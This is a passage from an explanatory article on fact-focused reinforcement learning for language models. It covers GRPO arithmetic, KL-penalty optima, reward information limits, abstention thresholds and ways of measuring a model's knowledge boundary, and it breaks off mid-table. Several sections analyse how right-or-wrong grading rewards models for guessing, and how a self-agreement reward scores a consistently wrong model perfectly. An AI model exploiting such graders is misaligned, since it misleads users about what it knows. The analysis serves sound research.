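# Reinforcement learning for factual accuracy and the knowledge boundary of language models

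## What a model knows, what it says, and what the reward changes

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. During pretraining, developers adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, and the weights come to encode many facts as a by-product. The model can then answer questions without looking anything up, but some of its answers are wrong, and these are as fluent as the correct ones. Fact-aware reinforcement learning is one attempt to reduce such errors. Developers score the model's answers for truth and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

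Reinforcement learning can raise a model's factual accuracy substantially, but it is less clear what changes inside the model. The model may use facts it already holds better, or the training may also add facts. Telling these apart requires being careful about what it means for a model to know something.

### One question, thirty answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, trivia questions and drew 30 answers to each. Repeated answers differ because the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software instead takes the most probable token at each step, without chance. Asked which French Canadian became Prime Minister of Canada in 1968, the model answered Jean Chrétien, who took office in 1993,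 21 times out of 30. It gave the right answer, Pierre Elliott Trudeau, 4 times.

Someone who asked once would probably conclude that the model does not know this fact, but the four correct samples suggest that it has some knowledge of it. Parametric knowledge is the set of facts stored in a model's weights, which it can use without looking anything up. Expressed knowledge is the set of facts that the model states under a given prompt and sampling setting. Expressed knowledge can change even when the weights do not. For example, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports that making models skip the reasoning text they normally write before an answer lowered performance on recall questions by 6.9% on average.

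Four correct answers in thirty don't prove that the model had stored the fact. Few French Canadians have led the country, so a model that knew their names but not their dates would sometimes answer Trudeau by chance. On another question from the same set, about which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the correct answer, once. That one correct answer is arguably better evidence of a stored association than the four Trudeau answers, because an obscure town is harder to guess than a famous politician.

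The knowledge boundary is the line between facts a model can produce from its weights and facts it cannot. Where that line falls depends on the method used to find it, as an example from *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) shows. The researchers asked Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its designation with a BMW engine. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", had a probability close to zero and never appeared in 1,000 samples. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to judge from the model's internal activations whether a proposed answer is correct. It ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second, ahead of every wrong candidate.

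So the fact is inside the knowledge boundary when judged by the model's activations, but not when judged by its greedy answer. Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge relative to a scoring method. They pair each correct answer to a question with each incorrect one and measure the share of pairs in which the method ranks the correct answer higher. For the B58, the share is 3 out of 8 when the score is the probability of generating the answer, and 8 out of 8 when the score comes from the classifier. Most of the training literature uses a cruder measure, which is whether a correct answer appears among some number of samples.

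Knowledge injection is training that makes a model able to state facts that it could not produce before by any amount of sampling or prompting. If a model correctly answers "Trudeau" in 4 of 30 samples before training and in all 30 afterwards, the training has changed the fact's accessibility (how often the correct answer appears when one samples the same question many times). This is not knowledge injection, because the model could already produce the answer.

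### Refuted, unsupported and missing

A reward can reduce one kind of factual error while leaving other kinds unchanged or making them worse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, use a checking procedure that distinguishes these kinds. They split a long answer into atomic claims, retrieve ten documents for each claim from a copy of Wikipedia, and have a verifier model decide whether the documents support the claim, refute it, or contain too little information to tell.

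Suppose a model writes a short biography of Pierre Trudeau, and we check its claims against an encyclopedia. The claim that he became prime minister in 1968 is supported, and the claim that he first took office in 1975 is refuted. The claim that he read a detective novel on the morning of his swearing-in is unsupported, because the encyclopedia neither confirms nor contradicts it. Unsupported claims are awkward because they might be true, and because their label depends on the evidence available. A larger archive could support or refute the claim about the novel with no change in the model.

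A fourth failure is omission, which leaves no claim to check. If the biography never mentions that Trudeau returned to office in 1980, nothing in it is false, but it leaves out something the reader wanted. To catch omissions, Li and colleagues start from a checklist of facts and mark each one as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it, or missing from it.

Claim precision is the share of stated claims that are true, and claim recall is the share of wanted facts that the answer states. If a biography makes 10 claims, of which 8 are true, and those 8 are among the 20 facts that a good biography would contain, its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. If the model learns to write only the 5 safest claims, all of them true, precision rises to 100% but recall drops to 25%, and the biography is less useful. A result that reports precision alone therefore doesn't show whether the model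 has become better informed or is only making fewer claims.

Here a contradictory hallucination is a claim that conflicts with established evidence, whatever the prompt contained and whatever the model says on other occasions. The literature uses "contradictory" in several ways. The survey of earlier work in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (Şenol, Bernard and Liu, 2026) counts as hallucination any content that lacks factual support, is inconsistent with itself, or clashes with the available evidence. It also repeats a common distinction between intrinsic hallucinations, which conflict with a source the user has supplied, and extrinsic ones, which nobody can verify. A claim can be contradictory in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a faithful summary of a document with a wrong date in it agrees with its source but conflicts with the facts. Similarly,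 the thirty answers about 1968 contradict one another, yet four of them are true.

The answer to a short question usually contains one claim, so omitting it means abstaining, for example by saying "I don't know". Şenol and colleagues sort responses into abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified correct answers and unqualified wrong ones. They point out that ordinary right-or-wrong grading loses some of these distinctions, because it scores both an abstention and a fabrication as zero.

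### From written answers to rewards

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on a much smaller set of examples. The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. Someone writes a question and the desired answer, and training raises the probability of that answer, token by token, regardless of what the model would have said by itself. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* When asked where a place called Benedict is located, PaLM 2-S, the Google model they studied, answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never the correct answer, Hubbard County. Supervised fine-tuning on this example still raises the probability of "Hubbard County".

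A model can learn new facts this way, but slowly and with side effects. In that study, the model took far longer to fit examples with unknown facts than examples with known ones, and it made more mistakes on other questions as it learned the unknown ones. A later paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), found that on facts a model had previously recalled reliably, ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy by roughly 13 percentage points, to about 80%.

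Reinforcement learning leaves the writing to the model. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, set out the correspondence with the general theory, in which an agent takes actions and collects rewards. The model is the policy, meaning the rule that selects actions. A complete answer is an action, and a grader turns the answer into a number, the reward. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ so as to maximise the expected reward

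$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x, y)],$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ an answer that the model $\pi_\theta$ samples, and $R$ the reward.

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ in what information reaches the weights, which matters for teaching a model new facts. In supervised fine-tuning, the string "Hubbard County" is part of the training text. In reinforcement learning, the grader may have that string, but it returns only a score for the answer the model gave. If the model answers Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas in four attempts, the four scores of zero count against those answers but don't indicate that the correct one is a county in Minnesota.

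The reward need not involve outside facts at all. Kale and Dhami have a model invent tasks, judge eight times over whether it could carry out each one, and collect as its reward the share of judgements that agree with the majority. Six out of eight in agreement gives 0.75. No fact about the world enters from outside, so whatever such a model gains, it does not gain from an answer key. (The scheme rewards agreement and not correctness, so a model that is consistently wrong about its own abilities gets full marks.)

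### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Most of the arithmetic in this field comes from one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning. It grades answers on a curve. For each question the model samples a group of complete answers, called rollouts, and the grader scores them. The algorithm then compares each rollout with the rest of its group. In the form that Li and colleagues give, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

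$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and they set every advantage to zero.

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that rollout more probable, and a negative one makes them less probable. Clipping and the KL penalty keep the steps small. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set proportion from its value when the rollouts were drawn. The KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a fixed reference version, typically the model as it was before training. The updated model then generates new rollouts, and the process repeats. *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of five, a clipping limit of 20% and a very light KL penalty with a weight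 of 0.001, and went through the training questions eight times.

Suppose each group has 8 rollouts, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. When one rollout is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. When four are correct, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct rollout gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. When none is correct, all the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the group.

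| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none present |

(These figures use the population standard deviation. Some software divides by 7 instead of 8 inside the square root, which gives +2.47 and −0.35 for the group with one correct rollout and changes nothing of substance.)

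In general, if a share $p$ of the group is correct, a correct rollout receives $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The rarer a correct answer is, the more strongly the algorithm reinforces it when it appears. This helps with facts like the one about 1968. If the model says "Trudeau" with a probability of 4 in 30, about 68% of groups of eight will contain at least one correct rollout. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, fewer than 1% of groups will, and nearly all the computation spent on the question is wasted.

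This sparsity can keep training from improving a model. Yang and colleagues trained three small models on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. The untrained models scored between 3.6% and 5.4%, and training changed each score by less than one point. The grader also matters, because exact matching gives no credit for a correct answer in different words and so leaves more groups from which the model can learn nothing. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2% to 46.4% when another language model judged whether answers meant the same as the reference. When the grader required an exact match, the trained model reached only 32.1%.

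A group with no correct answer can still update the model if the reward has more than two levels. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1, an abstention 0 and a correct answer +1, and that seven rollouts are wrong and one is "I don't know". By the same arithmetic as before, the abstention gets +2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38. The model becomes more likely to abstain on that question, but it hasn't learned a new fact or started to state one it already knew. Under the two-level reward, the same group would have produced no update, so the scoring rule partly determines which of the possible changes a researcher will later observe.

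### Two accounts of the gain

One view, which we can call the elicitation account, is that fact-aware reinforcement learning mainly changes how a model uses what it learned in pretraining. The model declines more of the questions it would get wrong, makes fewer claims that conflict with the evidence, and recalls stored facts more reliably. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about supervised fine-tuning, finding that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently. Yang and colleagues make the fullest case that the account applies to reinforcement learning. They argue that training shifts probability among answers the model could already give, so that a correct answer that had a low probability becomes the top answer.

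Some work assumes the elicitation account. Li and colleagues, for example, build their checklists only from claims that the untrained model produced and Wikipedia supported. This may well be a sensible reward design, but its success is weak evidence for the account, because the checklist never rewards facts absent from the model's earlier output.

According to the injection account, all of this happens, and the training also puts new content into the model. In a parallel dispute about reasoning, *ProRL* (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) claims that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. New facts would most plausibly enter the model through lucky guesses. Suppose a training question asks for the month in which an obscure official was born, and the model has no idea. A random guess is right one time in twelve, so about half of all groups of eight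 guesses will contain at least one correct answer. The grader gives a correct guess the same reward as a remembered answer, so after enough passes the model may give the right month every time.

The model has learned a new fact in the everyday sense, since its weights now hold an association that pretraining never put there. But this doesn't meet the strict definition of injection, because sampling could produce the correct month all along. Sampling tests will therefore count some learned guesses as improved recall. This problem is worst when there are few plausible answers, as with months, and fades when there are many, as with Hubbard County.

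The accounts make different predictions in three places, some more sharply than others. The weakest test is how errors fall. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong might, after training, get 40 right, 20 wrong and abstain on 40, or it might get 60 right and 40 wrong. Errors drop in both cases, so a lower error rate alone doesn't show whether training injected new facts. The first pattern requires no new facts, only some usable sign of which answers are unreliable. The same is true of a long answer that only drops its refuted claims. Injection can show up only where the number of correct statements grows, and better recall could also explain that growth.

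A sharper test is whether reinforcement learning helps with facts that never appeared in samples before training. If it only redistributes probability, it should mostly fix answers to questions the untrained model already got right some of the time, and its gains should approach zero where the correct answer never came up. If it injects facts, the trained model should answer questions that the untrained model could not get right in any number of attempts. But no experiment can draw unlimited samples, and an answer with a probability of 0.5% is absent from 128 samples about 53% of the time. "Never sampled" therefore always means "rare or absent", and defenders of elicitation can attribute any surprising gain to an answer that was merely rare.

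The third test uses facts that were not in the training questions. Reinforcing a guess about one official's birth month gives no information about another's. Plain injection should therefore improve accuracy on the trained facts and little beyond them, whereas a general improvement in access should also help with untrained facts. For this reason, Yang and colleagues removed from their test sets every question about the same fact as a training question, which cut the Natural Questions test set from 3,610 questions to 3,300. Gains that remain after this filtering are hard to explain as injection. They don't quite prove better recall either, because a model may also learn what form of answer the grader accepts, such as a full date instead of a year, which would help on trained and untrained facts alike.

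## Theory: what a reward for accuracy can and cannot teach

According to the elicitation account, a reward for accuracy moves probability among answers the model could already give. If training includes a KL penalty, one can calculate how much probability should move.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to a question before training, and $\pi(y)$ the probability afterwards. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, training tries to maximise

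$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away from its starting version. Since $R(y)$ equals $\beta \log e^{R(y)/\beta}$, the two sums combine into one:

$$-\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper probability distribution $\pi^*$. The objective is then $\beta \log Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Training cannot change $Z$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible result is to match $\pi^*$ exactly:

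$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

An answer's probability after training is proportional to its probability before training times exp(reward/β). If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 22,026. A correct answer that starts at 2% has odds of 0.02 to 0.98, or 0.0204. Training raises these odds to about 450 to 1, a probability of 99.8%. A correct answer that starts at one in a billion ends at about 0.002%, so the model still almost never gives it.

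| Starting probability of the correct answer | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.8% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2.2% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 33% | almost 100% |

Support for the elicitation account depends heavily on the weight of the KL penalty, $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the result seems to fit that account, because training makes correct answers the model gave occasionally much more likely and leaves the rest out of reach. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the probability of the one-in-a-billion answer to 33%. Yang and colleagues used 0.001, which gives a factor of $e^{1000}$, a 435-digit number. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) write the GRPO objective with no KL term, so the optimum puts all the probability on correct answers, however unlikely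 they were at the start. The KL result therefore places no useful limit on what a model could learn when the penalty is weak or absent.

Real training runs also only approximate the optimum. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which changes their size relative to the penalty, and developers usually stop training before the probabilities have settled. The derivation assumes the model can set its probabilities for each question separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all questions.

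The formula still shows how a model can make fewer errors without learning anything. This example uses the three-level reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, again with $\beta = 0.1$. The model starts with a one-in-a-billion chance of answering correctly, a 2% chance of abstaining and a 98% chance of giving a wrong answer. At the optimum, it abstains 99.7% of the time, answers wrongly 0.2% of the time and answers correctly only about 0.1% of the time. If the correct answer had also started at 2%, it would have ended up with almost all of the probability.

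### Answers that never come up

The formula describes where training would end if it could run perfectly. In practice, the model has to find correct answers by sampling them, and a grader cannot reward an answer that the model never gives. Li and Ng put this argument formally, as part of an attempt to explain why reasoning models trained only on final answers make more false statements. The direction in which training moves the weights is the gradient of the expected reward,

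$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

If a model gives one particular wrong answer with certainty, then $R(y)$ is zero for every answer it samples, so the gradient is zero and training does not correct the model. Li and Ng call this a spurious local optimum, though they add that it is, strictly speaking, a minimum on a plateau, because giving a correct answer any probability would raise the expected reward.

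The theorem requires a probability of exactly zero, which a language model never assigns because softmax, the function that turns its internal scores into probabilities, gives every token some chance. Software can make some answers unreachable by cutting off the least likely tokens during sampling, but Yang and colleagues sampled from the full distribution. For a model sampled this way, the argument is therefore about how many rollouts it takes for a correct answer to appear. If a correct answer has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $N$ rollouts is $1-(1-p)^N$.

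Yang and colleagues' models made 40 attempts at each of 10,000 training questions, with five rollouts on each of eight passes. If the probability of a correct answer stayed at 1 in 1,000, a model would have a 3.9% chance of answering a given question correctly at least once in 40 attempts. Across 10,000 such questions, it would do so on about 390. If the probability were one in a billion, the chance of at least one correct answer in the whole run would be about 1 in 2,500. The argument is therefore strong for extremely improbable answers, but much weaker for answers that merely fail to appear in a hundred or so samples.

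Rare successes also make learning erratic, because most attempts teach the model nothing and the occasional success produces a large jump. Li and Ng calculate that the variance of the gradient is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p = 0.5$ and shrinks towards zero as correct answers become rarer. They wrongly conclude that the variance is extremely high when $p$ is small. It is high only relative to the average gradient. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ times the mean, so it equals the mean at $p = 0.5$ and is about 32 times the mean at $p = 0.001$.

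They also argue that a model must keep its answers varied to find the rare correct ones, and that this variety increases the risk of false statements. The proof assumes that every unexplored answer has some minimum probability, so the argument is more useful as an intuition than as a theorem. The trade-off is still real, because most guesses at unknown facts will be false.

The sampling argument also applies to abstentions. Goldberg (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a model may never produce "I don't know" on its own, in which case no reward can encourage it. The worked example above avoided this problem because the model started with a 2% chance of abstaining. Goldberg suggests training first on some supervised examples of abstaining, then continuing with reinforcement learning.

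Both arguments so far look at one question at a time, but an update on one question changes the weights that the model uses for all the others. To a first approximation, reinforcing answer $y$ to question $x$ changes the log-probability of another answer $y'$ to another question $x'$ by

$$\Delta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \approx \eta\, A\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x),$$

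where $\eta$ is the size of the training step and $A$ the advantage. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the second answer becomes more likely although the model never sampled it and no grader ever saw it. Yang and colleagues found gains on questions outside the training set, including some whose correct answers had not appeared in 128 samples, so the strict claim that only sampled answers can improve is false.

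This gives little support to the injection account. A score on one fact carries no information about an unrelated one, so the improvement most likely draws on knowledge already in the weights. Related facts are an exception, since learning when one minister took office narrows down when the previous one left.

### How much a score can convey

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information, enough to halve the number of equally likely possibilities. It carries a full bit only if the model is right half the time. A birthday with 365 equally likely values takes $\log_2 365$, or about 8.5 bits, to specify. If the model's first guess is random, a wrong answer rules out one date and conveys about 0.004 bits. A right answer conveys all 8.5 bits but occurs on average only once in 365 attempts. The average is about 0.027 bits per rollout.

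It is tempting to conclude that rewards carry too little information to teach facts, but the total is not small. The 40 attempts at each of 10,000 questions add up to 400,000 scores, and 400,000 bits would be enough to specify about 47,000 birthdays. The real limitation is that scores for wild guesses are nearly always zero, and so they carry far less than their maximum. How severe this is depends on the number of plausible answers:

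| Unknown fact | Equally likely answers | Bits needed | Chance of at least one correct guess in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | almost 100% |
| Month of birth | 12 | 3.6 | 97% |
| US state of birth | 50 | 5.6 | 55% |
| Birthday (day and month) | 365 | 8.5 | 10% |
| Full date of birth within a century | 36,525 | 15.2 | 0.1% |

A model that guessed at random about 10,000 unknown birthdays would therefore hit the right date at least once for about 1,000 of them. One hit is not enough to learn a date, because a single update raises the date's probability only somewhat and the model may not guess it again on later passes. But hits would recur for birth months and yes-or-no questions, so lucky guesses there can become new stored facts, as the injection account predicts.

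A more detailed reward loosens the limit by carrying more information. Li and Ng use a verifier to label each sentence of the model's reasoning as supported by the evidence, neutral or contradicted. These three possible labels can carry up to 1.6 bits per sentence, and the model receives some signal even when its final answer is wrong. Written corrections from graders would convey even more, but training on them begins to resemble supervised learning.

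Together, these arguments imply that injecting facts through rewards is inefficient, and almost impossible for facts with many possible values. They don't rule it out for facts that a model can guess.

### When answering pays

Teaching a model to decline questions requires much less information, because one rule can cover many questions. Let $p$ be the model's chance of being right if it answers. If a correct answer earns +1 and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0, answering earns $p$ on average, so the model should always guess, however poor its chances. If a wrong answer earns −1 instead, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average, so the model should answer only if $p$ exceeds 50%.

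More generally, let a correct answer earn $a$, an abstention $b$, and a wrong answer $-c$. Answering pays when

$$p > \frac{b+c}{a+c}.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ the threshold is $c/(1+c)$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn this around. To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$, they set the penalty at $t/(1-t)$. A 50% threshold requires a penalty of 1 and a 90% threshold a penalty of 9. (For 75% they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

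Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect as a penalty for errors. Scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0.5 and wrong answers 0 also gives a threshold of 50%. GRPO compares rewards within a group and divides by their spread, so it treats these scores the same as +1, 0 and −1.

That division can also cancel the effect of raising the penalty for wrong answers. Suppose that two of five rollouts abstain and the other three give the same wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong answer −0.82. With a penalty of 9, the advantages are the same, because the spread of the rewards is nine times as large. If the three answers had been correct, each would have received +0.82 and each abstention −1.22. Over many questions of this kind, the model gains by answering whenever it is right more than half the time, whatever the penalty. A developer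 who sets the penalty at 9 to get a 90% threshold may therefore end up with one closer to 50%. The size of the penalty does matter when correct and wrong answers appear in the same group, and omitting the division restores the intended threshold.

The threshold is only useful if the model can tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions right, and the reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model can't identify which 40 it would get right, it scores −20 by answering everything and 0 by answering nothing, so it learns to abstain on everything. If it can identify 30 questions on which it is right 90% of the time, it can answer only those and score 27 − 3 = 24. It learns no new facts in either case, and in the second it gives 27 correct answers instead of the 40 it would give by answering everything.

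Kalai and colleagues extend their theory to long answers by counting any answer with at least one falsehood as an error. If an answer makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 35%. A model graded this way would do best to make a single safe claim, so a reward for long answers has to give some credit for the amount of correct information.

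### Why pretrained models guess, and why tests reward it

Kalai and colleagues use the threshold in a broader theory of why models make false statements. They begin with pretraining and assume that the training text contains no errors. They relate generating statements to judging whether a statement is valid.

They imagine a test that consists half of true statements from the training distribution and half of randomly chosen false ones. Any language model can take this test if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. They then prove that

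$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta,$$

where err is the share of false statements the model generates, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the test, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model's own statements and true training statements fall above the cutoff. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, since otherwise the developers could lower the training loss by simply scaling the probabilities above the cutoff up or down.

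For birthdays, for example, the second term is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates for every correct one. If the training text never gives someone's birthday, the model can do no better than chance at judging proposed dates, so its error rate on the test is close to one half. A calibrated model that generates birthday statements about such people will therefore nearly always be wrong.

For arbitrary facts with no pattern behind them, the theory estimates a minimum error rate from the share that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This figure is rough because the full theorem subtracts several corrections, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. Before subtracting $\delta$, the 20% minimum falls to under 8% with a million examples and to about 18% with a hundred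 million.

The meaning of "error" also varies within this line of work. *Innovation* (2026) notes that in the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a fact is any statement that the document distribution can produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it says something Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true, so unsupported and contradictory claims both count as hallucinations. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, and since it assumes that all the training text is valid, its bound covers both definitions.

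False statements are still avoidable after further training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that answered only from a fixed database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be a badly calibrated model of text, but users don't need it to model text well. Further training can thus remove errors about birthdays the model doesn't know by teaching it to abstain, without teaching it the birthdays.

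"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes the persistence of errors to evaluation. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks it reviews grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit at best. Right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. If two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, one that abstains on the rest scores 60, and one that guesses and gets 4 more right scores 64. If each error also lost a point, the first would score 60 and the second 28.

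The proposed solution is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. One model could then, in principle, adjust its caution to suit whatever confidence threshold the penalty implies. If the threshold is hidden, only a model that is always right can be best at every threshold.

The mathematics of the incentive is simple and hard to dispute, but the paper doesn't establish how much of the guessing in released models comes from it. Vempala, a co-author, describes the work as entirely theoretical in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research. Benchmarks affect a model through the choices of developers, who can train with a different reward from the one a leaderboard uses. The paper does reproduce an OpenAI result showing that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.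 That is a problem for any reward that relies on a confidence threshold, because training may make the model's confidence a less reliable basis for deciding when to abstain.

### Supervised answers and invented ones

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a different reason for preferring reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers out of it. If a supervised example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already holds the answer, the example teaches it to state what it knows. If the example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the answer, *Solo*, is not in the graph, the example teaches the model to give answers it has no basis for, even though the title in the example is correct.

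Conversely, training a model to say "I don't know" to a question it could answer teaches it to withhold information. People who write training examples usually can't tell which questions the model can answer. Answers copied from a stronger model have the same problem, because the two models know different things.

Goldberg argues that a model trained on an answer it doesn't know may just memorise that answer, which does no harm but little good. If it generalises from such examples, however, it learns to make things up. He thinks reinforcement learning avoids this because the model writes its own answers, and invented ones will mostly score badly.

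As the threshold calculation shows, this last claim holds only if an error scores lower than an abstention. If both score 0, an invented answer never scores worse than an abstention and sometimes scores better, so reinforcement learning rewards invention as well. Goldberg does suggest a reward that meets this condition, with a high score for correct answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but he warns that it is hard to get right and that a model may learn to abstain too often.

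The argument also doesn't show that supervised training must fail. A developer can sample the model's answers to find out what it knows, then write "I don't know" only for questions it gets wrong. Readers of Goldberg's post also objected that fine-tuning normally updates all the weights, so training on the Han Solo question would add *Solo* to the graph, much as pretraining would have done. Experiments are needed to determine whether models learn the fact, the bad habit or both.

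One reader also cited OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, an earlier model, where supervised versions hallucinated less than versions trained on human feedback. Another replied that this held only for the largest model size. Either way, the comparison is a poor test of a reward for truth, because the feedback came from people's preferences. The Decoder reports that Schulman saw this as a weakness. Raters may lack the information to check a claim and approve of whatever sounds convincing. A reward model trained on their rankings also predicts which of two answers is better without usefully measuring how much better. The threshold for answering depends on that difference, because it is set by how bad an error is relative to the value of a correct answer.

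## How a knowledge boundary is measured before and after training

In theory, what a model can learn about a fact from a reward depends mostly on how often it already gives the right answer. To tell whether training elicits facts the model already knew or injects new ones, researchers therefore have to establish before training which facts the model can produce. The several methods for doing this can give results that differ by a factor of two on the same questions.

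Gekhman and colleagues show the spread in *Inside-Out*. They put about 1,700 questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The questions asked for a person's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. For each question they collected one greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. Averaged over the models, the share of questions with a known answer was anywhere from 21% to 44%:

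| What counts as knowing the answer | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| The greedy answer is correct | 21.2% |
| The most frequent of the sampled answers is correct | 22.0% |
| A classifier reading the model's activations picks a correct answer from the samples | 23.7% |
| The same, after the researchers add the reference answer if it is missing | 32.0% |
| At least one sampled answer is correct | 44.3% |

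### One greedy answer

The measure that takes the least compute is to ask each question once with greedy decoding and compare the answer with a reference. It is repeatable, and it resembles what a user sees. But it reduces a continuous probability to right or wrong, so a small change in the model can produce a large change in the score. Suppose that on each of 100 questions a model gives the correct one-word answer with probability 49% and a particular wrong one with probability 51%. Its greedy score is 0 out of 100. If training moves two percentage points of probability from the wrong answer to the correct one on every question, the score becomes 100 out of 100.

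Greedy decoding can also miss the model's most probable answer, because it commits to one token at a time. Suppose a model starts an author's name with "John" with probability 40%, followed by any of ten equally likely surnames, and with "Mary" with probability 35%, always followed by "Shelley". Greedy decoding starts with "John" and ends on a name with a probability of 4%, although "Mary Shelley" has a probability of 35%. This makes little difference for short answers. In *Inside-Out*, choosing the most probable complete answer from the samples raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 22.3%.

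A greedy answer can also be correct just because it is a common one. A model that always answers "the United States" when asked where a film was made will often be right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore left out questions about countries, professions and musical genres, where a common value is a decent guess.

### Repeated samples and the four categories

Asking many times gives a rate instead of a verdict. In their 2024 study of fine-tuning, Gekhman and colleagues wrote ten prompts for each type of question, each containing four solved examples. For every prompt they took one greedy answer and 16 random ones, or 170 answers per question, and then sorted the questions into four categories:

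| Category | Ten greedy answers | 160 random answers | Share of 81,700 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
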